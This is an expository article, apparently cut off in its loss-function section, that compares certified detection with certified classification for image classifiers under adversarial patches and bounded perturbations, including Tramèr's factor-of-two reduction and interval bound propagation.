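# Certified detection versus certified correct classification of adversarial inputs

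## What does each guarantee promise?

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An attacker who knows how the network works can alter an image so that the network returns a wrong label, even though the change would not mislead a person. The altered image is called an adversarial input. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, gives the usual road example, in which a few stickers on a stop sign cause a car's vision system to label it as a speed limit sign.

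Every proof begins by fixing a *perturbation set* A(x), which contains all the altered versions of an input x that the attacker is allowed to produce. Without such a limit nothing could be proved, since the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. One common choice lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. Here A(x) contains every image x′ whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most a budget ε. If ε = 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

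The other common choice is the adversarial patch. The attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside one region of limited size, usually a square, placed anywhere on the image. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, write the altered image as x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″. The grid p has ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere, x″ is the attacker's own picture, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the formula keeps x outside the square and puts x″ inside it. Under both choices, x belongs to its own perturbation set because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. Several of the definitions below depend on this.

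Researchers can test a defence by attacking it, but an attack program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image and fits in 37,249 positions. In each position, the attacker can fill it in 256 to the power of 3,072 ways, a number with roughly 7,400 digits. A better program may therefore find an attack that the last one missed. Xiang and Mittal describe two heuristic defences against patches, one based on digital watermarking and one on smoothing the image, that both failed against an attacker who had adapted to them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reports that many programs meant to detect small changes spread over the whole image failed in the same way.

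A *certificate* is a proof, for one input, that a stated property holds for every member of its perturbation set. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as well as accidental changes, as long as they stay inside the set. Huang, Ma and Li (2021) point out in *PatchCensor* that a proof against the worst possible patch also covers a blurred spot on the lens in the same region. If the set allows only one small square patch, the certificate does not cover a second patch or a larger one.

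### The two guarantees side by side

Some classifiers can return a *rejection*, written ⊥, instead of a label. Papers also call this abstention, a detection class, a warning or an alert. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, explain why one might want it. A diagnostic program that detects possible tampering can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop or hand over to a person. Neither needs the right answer to do this, only a sign that its own answer is doubtful.

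Let f be the classifier and y the true label of x. The property that a certificate establishes can then be either of these:

| Guarantee | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Certified classification | Every altered version receives the correct label | f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x) |
| Certified detection | Every altered version receives the correct label or a rejection | f(x′) = y or f(x′) = ⊥, for every x′ in A(x) |

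Certified correct classification is called certified recovery in the patch literature, because the defence recovers the right label from a tampered image. Certified detection guarantees that an attack either triggers an alarm or fails to change the answer. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park et al., 2020), one of the earliest certified detection methods for patches, describes this as a bind for the attacker.

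Any proof of certified classification is also a proof of certified detection. If every altered version receives the label y, then every altered version receives either y or a rejection. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker can cause a model with only a detection certificate to reject the input, leaving the user without a label. A classification certificate guarantees the correct label even during an attack. For this reason, *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on certified classification under patches, calls detection the weaker notion.

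Certified detection is a weaker guarantee than one would like. A model that rejects every input satisfies it for every image, because it never gives an altered image a wrong label. Some real defences have a setting that produces this behaviour. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a patch defence named HiCert with a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. They note that at a threshold of 1 it certifies every clean image and warns on every input.

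### The joint criterion

The usual repair is to demand something of the clean image as well. In Tramèr's Definition 3, a classifier with a rejection output succeeds on an input x with true label y only if

- f(x) = y, so that the model accepts the unaltered input and labels it correctly, and
- f(x′) = y or f(x′) = ⊥ for every x′ in A(x).

This is the *joint criterion*. The model that rejects everything now fails on every image, which is Tramèr's reason for including the first clause. He states the definition for distances, but it doesn't depend on distance, so it applies unchanged to patches. Certified classification still implies the joint criterion, because x is in A(x) and a proof that every member of A(x) receives the label y therefore covers the clean image too. Certified classification is thus the strongest of the three properties, followed by the joint criterion and then certified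 detection alone. As for the gap between the first two, Tramèr shows that the option to reject is, in theory, worth a factor of two in distance if one ignores the amount of computation required.

Some authors use separate error rates for clean and altered inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi define the natural error as the share of clean inputs that the model mislabels or rejects, and the adversarial error as the share of inputs for which some altered version receives a wrong label without being rejected. They note that minimising the adversarial error alone is useless, because rejecting everything brings it to zero. They instead minimise a weighted sum of the two, where the weight expresses how much worse a wrong answer is than a rejection. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) makes the same distinction for problems with two classes, counting abstentions as errors on clean observations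 but not on perturbed ones.

An input fails the joint criterion exactly when it contributes to the natural error, the adversarial error or both, so the share of failures is at least the larger of the two errors and at most their sum. If a model has a natural error of 10% and an adversarial error of 20%, between 20% and 30% of inputs fail the joint criterion, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The joint criterion drops the weight between the two errors, so a needless rejection counts as much as a successful attack.

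The joint criterion also has a gap, because its first clause protects only the clean image. A model that accepted exactly the photographs in the test set, and rejected any picture that differed from one of them by a single brightness step in a single pixel, could pass the criterion on every test image. It would be useless with a real camera, which never takes exactly the same picture twice. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) objects that the criterion lets a model reject even infinitesimal perturbations without penalty. It proposes a separate loss for rejections and scores each input by the worse of its misclassification loss and its rejection loss. The certified literature has mostly kept the simpler criterion, so a detector's very good results may partly reflect this gap.

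### Wrong label or changed label

The defenses in patch papers usually attach a warning to the label instead of withholding it. The two are equivalent if the user treats a label with a warning as no label. The papers differ on which altered images must trigger the warning, and the HiCert paper, by Zhou and colleagues, divides the field into two camps on this question.

In one version of the guarantee, the defence must warn on every altered image that the model labels wrongly (f(x′) ≠ y). This is the table's definition of certified detection, and Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and HiCert use it. Xiang and Mittal, for example, claim that for a certified image their defence will "either predict y correctly or alert".

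The other kind of guarantee requires a warning on every altered image whose label has changed, that is, whenever f(x′) ≠ f(x). PatchCensor offers this guarantee, as does *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The group behind *CrossCert* switched to the first kind in its later HiCert paper.

When the model labels the clean image correctly, f(x) = y, so the two requirements are the same. They differ when the model mislabels the clean image, for example by labeling a cliff warning sign as "no speed limit".

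- The attacker adds a patch, and the label stays "no speed limit". Under the changed-label convention nothing has happened, and the defence may let the image through with its certificate intact. Under the wrong-label convention it must warn.
- The attacker does nothing. The clean sign is a member of its own perturbation set and carries a wrong label, so a wrong-label certificate can exist only if the defence warns on the clean sign too. A changed-label certificate can exist without any warning there.
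- Somebody adds a patch that happens to turn the label into "cliff". The changed-label convention now requires a warning, although the model has finally got the sign right. The wrong-label convention does not.

Zhou and colleagues object that the changed-label camp underestimates the attacker, who may well know the true label and be content with the mistake the model already makes. One possible use of such a patch is to switch off a warning that the clean image would have set off. This seems right for a system whose purpose is to keep wrong labels from reaching the brakes. The other convention has one real advantage, which is that a proof about changed labels does not need the true label, and in use nobody supplies the true label. (For this reason Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, put the model's own label in place of the true one when they certify inputs that arrive after deployment.)

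The same divide exists in certified classification, but it matters less there. The CrossCert and MRCert papers both define certified recovery as a label that stays the same over the whole perturbation set, and the MRCert paper, by Zhou and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the clean label is correct. Proving that the label stays the same gives the guarantee in the first row of the table only if the clean label is correct; otherwise, it certifies a wrong label.

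The HiCert experiments used a network that mislabelled 8,751 of the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the wrong-label convention, the usual proof method for patches could certify only one of those 8,751 images. Before HiCert, the wrong-label guarantee was therefore practically unavailable for more than a sixth of the test set. For these images, the changed-label guarantee, where a defence offered it, certified that the wrong label would not change to a different one without detection.

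### Certified accuracy

A certificate concerns one input. To evaluate a whole defence, researchers run the proof method on clean test images with known labels and report the *certified accuracy*, which Huang and colleagues define as the share of images that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate. Because this definition excludes images the model mislabels, both sides of the dispute over conventions report the same number for the same network and proof method.

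Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are safe. The proof methods are *sound*, meaning that the stated property holds whenever the method issues a certificate. They are also *incomplete*, meaning that the property may hold even when the method issues none. This is because the proofs assume a stronger attacker than the real one, for instance by supposing that a patch can force any output from every part of the computation it touches. If the image is safe even under that assumption, the proof succeeds. If not, either a real attack exists or the assumption was too generous, and the failed proof does not show which. According to Zhou and colleagues, every certified patch defence they know of is incomplete in this way, for both classification and detection, except the trivial one that warns on every input.

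Testing a defence with real attacks gives an upper bound on the share of images that are safe, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. The HiCert study measured both shares on the same defences, and each time more images survived the attacks than had certificates. The share that is actually safe lies between the two.

Papers differ on whether certified accuracy includes a clean image that the model classifies correctly and that has a detection certificate, but that triggers a warning. They do not always state their choice. The joint criterion excludes such images. The HiCert paper lists Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ among the works that exclude them, and PatchCensor, CrossCert and HiCert itself among those that count them. Papers also differ on whether warnings on clean images count as errors in clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that their defence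 has the same clean accuracy on ImageNet as the undefended network, 81.8%. Xiang and colleagues call this way of counting flawed in three of the results they list, because it does not treat false alerts on clean images as errors.

### Ten images, counted every way

A small example with invented outcomes shows how much these choices matter. A classifier with a warning function processes ten test images. The second column shows whether it labels the clean image correctly, regardless of any warning, and the third shows whether it accepts that image or rejects it with a warning. The detection certificates follow the wrong-label convention.

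| Image | Label | Response to the clean image | Classification certificate | Detection certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | accepts | yes | yes |
| 4, 5 | right | accepts | no | yes |
| 6 | right | rejects | no | yes |
| 7 | right | rejects | no | no |
| 8 | right | accepts | no | no |
| 9 | wrong | accepts | no | no |
| 10 | wrong | rejects | no | yes |

No proof method can give Image 6 a classification certificate, because the perturbation set includes the clean image, which the model does not label. Image 9 cannot have a detection certificate, because the model accepts the clean image and labels it wrongly. The usual measures are as follows.

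| Measure | Images that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ignoring rejections | 1 to 8 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Clean accuracy, with rejections as errors | 1 to 5, and 8 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Certified classification accuracy | 1 to 3 | 3/10 = 30% |
| Certified detection accuracy, ignoring rejected clean images | 1 to 6 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Certified detection accuracy, with rejected clean images as errors (joint criterion) | 1 to 5 | 5/10 = 50% |
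| False alert ratio | 6 and 7, out of 1 to 8 | 2/8 = 25% |

The *false alert ratio* is the share of correctly labelled clean images that the defence rejects, so its denominator is eight and not ten.

One paper could truthfully report this model as 80% accurate with 60% certified detection, and another as 60% accurate with 50%. Certified classification is 30%, so the benefit of settling for detection is 30 points by the first count and 20 by the second. The two ways of counting can differ far more in practice, by almost 40 points at one setting of HiCert on ImageNet.

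The model rejects the clean version of image 7, but that warning does not protect altered versions. The image has no certificate, so an attacker may be able to find a patch that both produces a wrong label and removes the warning. The certified figure of 50% is a lower bound. If no attack on image 8 exists and the proof was too coarse to rule one out, the true share of images that meet the joint criterion is 60%.

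Image 10 has a valid detection certificate but is not counted in any accuracy figure because its label is wrong. To count such images, Zhou and colleagues add a *certified ratio*, the share of all test images that have a certificate, whether or not the label is right. Here it is 7/10. Under the changed-label convention, image 9 might have a certificate and image 10 might not. The ratio would still be 7/10, but the certified images would include one whose wrong label is accepted without a warning.

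Finally, if the warning function warned on every input, the underlying labels would not change, but every image would have a detection certificate. Certified detection accuracy that ignores rejections would rise from 60% to 80%, the maximum for this classifier. If rejected clean images counted as errors, it would fall to zero. On ImageNet, HiCert at a threshold of 1 would similarly score 82.5% by the first measure, equal to its network's clean accuracy, and zero by the second.

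## How much can a rejection option gain in theory?

Tramèr proved the factor of two for attacks limited by distance, using two constructions. One turns any detector that works up to distance ε into a classifier that works up to ε/2, and the other does the reverse.

Here f is a classifier that always returns a label, and g is a detector that returns either a label or the rejection ⊥. We call f robust at distance ε on an input x with true label y if it assigns y to every input within ε of x. We call g robust at distance ε on x if it meets the joint criterion for that distance. Both proofs deal with one input at a time, so a guarantee for an image under the old model becomes a guarantee for the same image under the new one.

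### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose g is robust at distance ε on x. Tramèr's classifier f handles an input x′, which may be an attack, as follows.

1. Run g on x′. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x′, search for any input z within ε/2 of x′ that g accepts, and return g(z).
3. If no such z exists, return a label at random.

To show that f is robust at distance ε/2 on x, suppose the attacker moves x to some x′ at most ε/2 away. If f answers at step 1, then x′ lies within ε of x and g did not reject it, so g's label must be y. If f answers at step 2, then z is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x by the triangle inequality. Since g accepted z, the label g(z) must be y. f never reaches step 3, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and g accepts x.

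This last step depends on the clause of the joint criterion that protects the clean image. The classifier can use any accepted input in range, without access to x, because all of them have the same label.

On clean inputs, f is at least as accurate as g. If g accepts an input, f outputs the same label as g. If g rejects one, the rejection counts as an error for g, but f may still classify the input correctly.

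### From a classifier to a detector

Suppose f is robust at distance ε/2 on x. The detector g computes f(x′) and searches for an input within ε/2 of x′ that f labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x′. Otherwise, it returns f(x′). So g rejects inputs near a decision boundary, the border between regions with different labels.

The detector g accepts the clean input x, because f gives the label y to everything within ε/2 of x and the search finds no disagreement. Now suppose the attacker moves x to some x′ at most ε away, and g accepts x′. Since g accepts x′, f gives a single label to everything within ε/2 of x′. The midpoint m between x and x′ lies within ε/2 of both, so f(m) = y and f(m) = f(x′). Therefore f(x′) = y, and the accepted label is correct.

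Clean accuracy does suffer here. The detector labels a clean input correctly only if f gives the right label to everything within ε/2 of it. Its clean accuracy, counting rejections as errors, therefore equals f's robust accuracy at ε/2. A classifier that labels 95% of clean images correctly but is robust at ε/2 on only 60% would become a detector with 60% clean accuracy.

Tramèr states this result for an arbitrary distance, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist. It does exist for the usual distances between images, since one can average two images pixel by pixel. For other distances it may not, and an example from coding theory shows that the result can then fail.

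### The parallel with error-correcting codes

A sender who expects noise on the line can restrict messages to a list of codewords that differ from one another in many places. If the receiver gets a string that is not on the list, the string was corrupted in transit. The receiver can then report an error or guess which codeword the sender meant.

The three-bit repetition code sends 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. Suppose the sender transmits 000.

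| Bits flipped | Example received | Receiver who only detects | Receiver who corrects by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | accepts as 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 010 | rejects | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | rejects | 1 (wrong) |
| 3 | 111 | accepts as 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

The three-bit repetition code detects two errors and corrects one. Tramèr's search uses the detector to reproduce majority voting. With ε = 2, the classifier searches within one flip of the received 010 and finds 000, 110 and 011. The detector accepts only 000, so the answer is 0. A search within two flips would also reach 111, which the detector accepts too, so the search could not determine the answer. In coding theory, the general method is called minimum distance decoding. In Tramèr's analogy, a clean image is a codeword and an adversarial image is a noisy codeword.

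The same code shows why the midpoint matters. Majority vote is correct when noise flips at most 1.5 bits, since that means at most one bit. If the construction worked for every distance, it would turn majority vote into a detector that handles three flips. No such detector exists, because three flips turn 000 into 111, and a detector must accept both. The proof fails because it needs a string 1.5 flips from each, and there is none. Images with whole-number colour values have a milder version of the problem. A classifier that is robust to 3 brightness steps gives a detector for 6 steps, but not necessarily for 7.

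Consider an example without rounding, with two clean points on a line, one at 0 with label A and one at 2 with label B. The best classifier splits the line at 1 and withstands any move shorter than 1. A move of exactly 1 can bring both points to the same spot, where any single label is wrong for one of them. A detector that accepts only the points 0 and 2 withstands any move shorter than 2. A move of 2 can turn one clean point into the other, which no defence can detect. In this example, rejection exactly doubles the size of the move that a defence can withstand.

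That detector rejects even a point at 0.001. Tramèr's second construction gives a slightly better detector. With ε = 1.8, it rejects every point within 0.9 of the split, so it accepts points below 0.1 and above 1.9.

### What carries over and what does not

| | Detector to classifier | Classifier to detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | no more needed | no more needed |
| Clean accuracy | the same or better | falls to the classifier's robust accuracy |
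| Computation | a search for each rejected input | a search for every input |

Both constructions change only how a trained model answers, so they do not increase sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error. Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing power therefore also apply to detectors. Tramèr's example is a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, who found tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then fail just as often at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's paper has ε/2 here, but the reduction gives 2ε.) A result by Schmidt and colleagues, that robust classification can need many more examples than ordinary classification, applies to detectors in the same way.

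An exhaustive search would take too much computation. With a budget of 8/255, the search covers every image within 4 brightness steps of the one received. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 9 to the power of 3,072 candidates, a number with 2,932 digits. A faster search would have to solve an optimisation problem over a neural network, and no known method does this efficiently in general.

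Hardness results that rest on computation therefore do not carry over to detection. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reviews several. Bubeck and colleagues described learning tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find one. Tramèr's construction would turn a robust detector for such a task into a robust classifier, but one too slow to contradict their result. So robust detection might be easy on a task where efficient robust classification is impossible.

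Codes again show how wide such a gap can be. The receiver needs only one matrix multiplication to check whether a string is a codeword of a linear code, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the nearest codeword in an arbitrary linear code. The McEliece encryption scheme relies on that difficulty.

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to build classifiers that withstand every efficient attacker, although no classifier for the same task withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power. The first construction would not work for a detector with this weaker kind of robustness, because an exhaustive search might find an accepted input with a wrong label that no efficient attacker could have found, and the classifier would then return that label.

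Whether computation matters for ordinary photographs is an open question, but Tramèr suspects that it does not matter much. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier robust, trains the network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. He concludes that a claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 should surprise people as much as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255, where the best classifier he knew of reached about 79%. He applied this comparison to 14 published detectors without certificates, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

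For certified defences the test is much weaker, as Tramèr acknowledges. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every image in the perturbation set. An efficient certified detector that beat the factor of two would therefore imply only a slow certified classifier with a better score, which would not be surprising. In theory, certified detection could be much easier than certified classification when computation is limited, although the certified results that Tramèr compared differed by only about two points from what the factor of two predicts.

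### Rejecting whatever cannot be certified

The second construction checks whether any nearby input has a different label. A certified classifier comes with a program that can often prove that none does, so a practical version of the construction can run this program on each incoming input and reject the input if the proof fails.

Wong and Kolter (2018) had already proposed this rule in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their program computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce when each pixel changes by at most ε. If the predicted label has the highest score everywhere in that region, the label is constant within ε of the input, and the user can check this without knowing the true label.

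They prove, without using a midpoint, that the rule rejects every misclassified input within ε of a correctly classified image. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image x correctly, and the attacker moves it to an x′ within ε that the classifier mislabels. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so no proof can exist that the label is constant within ε of x′, and the detector rejects x′.

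The detector also rejects some clean images. Some of these have a differently labelled neighbour. Others do not, but the region the program computes is too large for the proof to succeed, so a practical detector rejects more images than Tramèr's idealised one would.

Wong and Kolter's network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, mislabelled 1.80% of the clean test images. For ε = 0.1, 5.82% had no certificate for the correct label. The detector therefore rejects 4.02% of the test images even though the network labels them correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, the corresponding figures are 21.73% and 34.53%, so the detector rejects 12.80% of the test images that the network labels correctly.

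Wong and Kolter check a radius of ε to catch attacks of size ε, while Tramèr's construction checks only ε/2, and the two guarantees cover different images. By Wong and Kolter's argument, an MNIST detector that checks a radius of 0.1 catches or correctly labels every attack of size up to 0.1 on the 98.20% of images that the network labels correctly, including those whose clean version it rejects. By Tramèr's argument, the same detector also covers attacks up to 0.2, but only on the 94.18% of images that have a certificate when clean. Only the second figure meets the joint criterion. Someone who cares only about attacks up to 0.1 and wants fewer false alarms could therefore check a radius of 0.05, but would lose the guarantee on images whose clean version the detector rejects.

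The certificate can err only by rejecting an input unnecessarily. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* proposes a rule that needs less computation. It runs an attack to look for a differently labelled neighbour and rejects the input if the attack finds one. If the attack misses a neighbour that exists, the detector may accept an adversarial image. In tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks up to 8/255, the best version met the joint criterion on 57.1% of images, against 50.0% for adversarially trained networks that rejected inputs with low confidence. It searched a radius of only about 1.4/255, which kept the rejections of correctly labelled clean images near 5%. The joint-criterion figures were measured with attacks, so they are upper bounds.

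### What if small changes must not cause a rejection?

The factor of two assumes that the detector may reject any altered input, however slight the change. The same paper reports that on MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, a published detector called CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean images and met the joint criterion on 75.50% of images under attack. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some change no larger than 0.02.

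We can calculate what is lost by making the requirement stricter. Suppose f correctly labels everything within R of a clean input, the detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within r, and an altered input lies at distance D from the clean one.

- If D is at most R − r, everything within r of the altered input lies within R of the clean one, so the detector accepts it with the correct label.
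- If D is at most R + r, the region within r of the altered input and the region within R of the clean one overlap, so the detector either rejects it or returns the correct label.

A larger r therefore extends the range of detection and shortens the range of correct labels by the same amount, and the two ranges always add up to 2R. Tramèr's construction sets r = R, which leaves a detection range of 2R and guarantees acceptance only for the clean input itself. (The first bullet assumes a perfect check. A detector based on an incomplete certificate may reject some inputs that it should accept.)

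In the example with two points on a line, no other design can do better. If the detector must label everything within distance a of point 0 as A, and nothing within distance b of point 2 as A, then a + b must be less than 2, because otherwise some point would fall under both rules.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* proves the corresponding trade-off for two-class problems and shows that it is tight in the worst case. Suppose the detector must correctly label inputs perturbed by up to a fraction α of the budget ε, and may reject inputs perturbed more than that. With the best choice of r, it needs a classifier robust at (1 + α)ε/2. The gain over plain classification is a factor of 2/(1 + α), which is 2 when α is 0, 1.6 when α is 0.25, 1.33 when α is 0.5, and 1 (no gain) when α is 1. A user who wants answers on mildly noisy inputs should therefore expect a gain of less than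 a factor of 2.

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, use a rule that covers any perturbation set, whether or not a distance defines it. Their detector answers only if the classifier gives the same label to every clean image that could have produced the received one. For perturbations up to a distance γ, this amounts to r = γ. The classifier must have a constant label within 2γ of the clean image to guarantee that the detector never rejects a change of up to γ.

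They then use such detectors to build a classifier that needs no rejection option. The first detector may answer on only a tenth of the data, so they train a second classifier on the inputs where the first may reject, a third on what remains, and so on. The final model tries the detectors in order and returns the first answer it gets. This takes at most ln(2/e)/β rounds, where β is the share of inputs that each classifier handles robustly and e is the target error. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 53 rounds. They also show that the 2γ requirement is essential by giving a task where classifiers robust at only the original range, on half the data, cannot be combined into a robust classifier.

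### Beyond a fixed model and a bounded distance

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction. In transduction, the defender sees the unlabelled test inputs, which the attacker may already have altered, before choosing a model. If the best available classifier makes no errors up to a distance M, known guarantees for transduction alone cover attacks up to M/2. Adding rejection triples that distance to 3M/2.

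This does not violate the factor-of-two limit, since a defender who already had that best classifier could reach 2M with rejection. The advantage is in the number of training examples their proof requires, which grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a family of models can fit. The bound they prove for rejection alone grows exponentially. Their procedure may find no model that meets its conditions, and then it gives no guarantee.

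They used Tramèr's reduction to check their own experiment. Under their strongest attack, a practical version of the method reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, below the 79% that the best ordinary classifier achieved at 4/255. A result above 79% would have suggested that the attack was too weak.

Some attacks have no distance limit. (Patches have a size limit, but the number of changed pixels in a block does not behave like a distance, so Tramèr's proofs do not cover them.) Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means answering correctly anyway, when defenders and attackers have limited resources. They prove that the two are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where one question has many acceptable answers, they use cryptographic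 assumptions to construct an example in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, the reverse of the usual order of difficulty.

In a later version of that work, Gluch and colleagues point out that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their setting, because the attacker may submit arbitrary inputs, both sides have limited computing power, and the defender must limit the overall rate of alarms rather than give a guarantee for each input. They also explain that classification is special because each input has a single correct label, so when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Their defender raises an alarm on such disagreements. Tramèr's second proof also relies on inputs having a single correct label, because it needs the midpoint not to have two.

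## Does adding a detection class make a network easier to verify?

The detectors of Tramèr and of Wong and Kolter run a search or a proof on a finished classifier and must repeat it for every incoming image. Developers can instead train a network to reject images by adding one output to the usual classes, a *detection class* a. The network rejects an image whenever a has the highest score. This takes one pass through the network, the same as ordinary classification. Developers run the proof beforehand on clean test images whose labels they know.

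*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) proposed this design as a certified defence against small changes to every pixel. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several detection classes.

### What the verifier has to prove

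A *verifier* is a program that tries to produce a certificate. The last layer of a network computes a score z for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Let y be the true class and k a wrong one. The difference z_y − z_k is the margin of y over k. An ordinary classifier has a certificate if, for every wrong class k,

min over A(x) of (z_y − z_k) ≥ 0.

With a detection class, the condition for every wrong class k becomes

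min over A(x) of max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0.

If the new condition holds, then for every altered image, either y or a scores at least as high as every wrong class. The network therefore gives the right label or rejects the image, which is certified detection under the wrong-label convention.

The new condition is weaker because the larger of two margins is never below either one. To defeat an ordinary classifier, the attacker only has to push y below some wrong class. Here a single altered image must push both y and a below the same wrong class. (Certified classification, on the other hand, becomes harder in a network with a detection class, because y must then beat a as well.)

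Suppose the last hidden layer, the one just before the scores, has a single neuron, and its value h lies between 0 and 1 for every altered version of the image. For one wrong class k, let the margins be

- z_y − z_k = 1 − 1.4h
- z_a − z_k = −0.5 + 1.1h

| | Margin of y over k | Margin of a over k | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| h = 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Certified classification fails because the wrong class k beats y by 0.4 at h = 1. The detection class a doesn't beat k everywhere either. But the average of their two margins over k is linear in h and positive at both ends, so it is positive everywhere in between. The larger margin is at least the average, so at every h either y or a beats k, which proves detection against k.

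Checking that y or a wins at each end would not be enough. Suppose the margins of y and a over the wrong class are 1 and −2 at h = 0, and −2 and 1 at h = 1. Then y wins at one end and a wins at the other, but at h = 0.5 both margins are −0.5 and the wrong class wins. A weighted average of the margins avoids this problem if its weights are the same for all h, because it cannot dip in the middle as the larger of the two margins can.

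The weights need not be equal. In the first example, any weight on y between 1/3 and 0.6 gives a proof, with the rest on a. The best choice is 0.44, which cancels h and leaves a constant average of 0.16. In the second example, no weight works, because one end of the interval requires at least 2/3 and the other at most 1/3. The proof should fail here, since k does win at some h. By the minimax theorem, if the larger margin is non-negative over the whole interval, some weighting proves it. Averaging therefore loses nothing, provided the verifier has the exact interval.

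### Interval bound propagation

A real network has many hidden neurons, and the set of values they can take over the whole perturbation set is too complicated to describe exactly. Both papers start from *interval bound propagation* (IBP), a method that Gowal and colleagues published in 2018. It replaces the set with a box that is certain to contain it, made up of one interval for each neuron.

1. Start with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel.
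2. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. To get the centre of each new interval, do the same to the centres of the old ones. To get its half-width, multiply the old half-widths by the absolute values of the weights and add those up.
3. The network then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Apply it to both ends of the interval.
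4. Repeat up to the last hidden layer.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2u − v, where u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the neuron's value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every neuron takes about as much work as two passes through the network.

The intervals are never too narrow, so the certificates are sound, but the intervals are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 1 and 3, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. Its true value is always 0, but IBP puts it between −2 and 2, because IBP bounds each neuron separately and ignores that the two copies are always equal. The error grows with each layer.

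The detection proof would have the same problem if the verifier also put intervals around the final scores. In the first example, with z_k = 0, z_y lies between −0.4 and 1, and z_a lies between −0.5 and 0.6. Both intervals extend below zero, so the proof would fail, even though no value of h makes both scores negative at once. The verifier therefore uses intervals only up to the last hidden layer and handles the last step exactly, using the weighted average.

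For given weights, the verifier can easily find the worst case over the box, because the weighted margin is a sum with one term per hidden neuron. It takes the lower end of the interval for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper end for each neuron with a negative one. It still has to choose the weights. With one detection class, the guaranteed margin depends only on the weight on y. It is piecewise linear in that weight and bends only where some neuron's coefficient passes through zero, as the coefficient of h does at 0.44, so its maximum is at a bend or an endpoint. According to Baharlouei and colleagues, the 2021 method finds this maximum exactly by sorting a finite list of candidate values, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n hidden neurons.

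Poor weights can make the proof fail, but they can't produce a false certificate, because the larger margin is at least as large as any weighted average of the margins. This matters when there are several detection classes, because the verifier then has to approximate the best weights.

### Training for the proof

Interval bounds are so loose that a network needs training with them before they certify much. The loss that Baharlouei and colleagues attribute to the 2021 paper has three terms:

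L_total = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

Each term uses the cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the network gives the desired class a much higher score than the others.

- L_natural is the penalty on clean images, with the true label as the desired class. Rejecting a clean image therefore counts as a mistake.
- L_robust is the largest penalty that any altered image can cause, again with only the true label as the desired class.
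- L_abstain is also a worst case over altered images, but each altered image incurs the smaller of two penalties, one with the true label as the desired class and one with the detection class.

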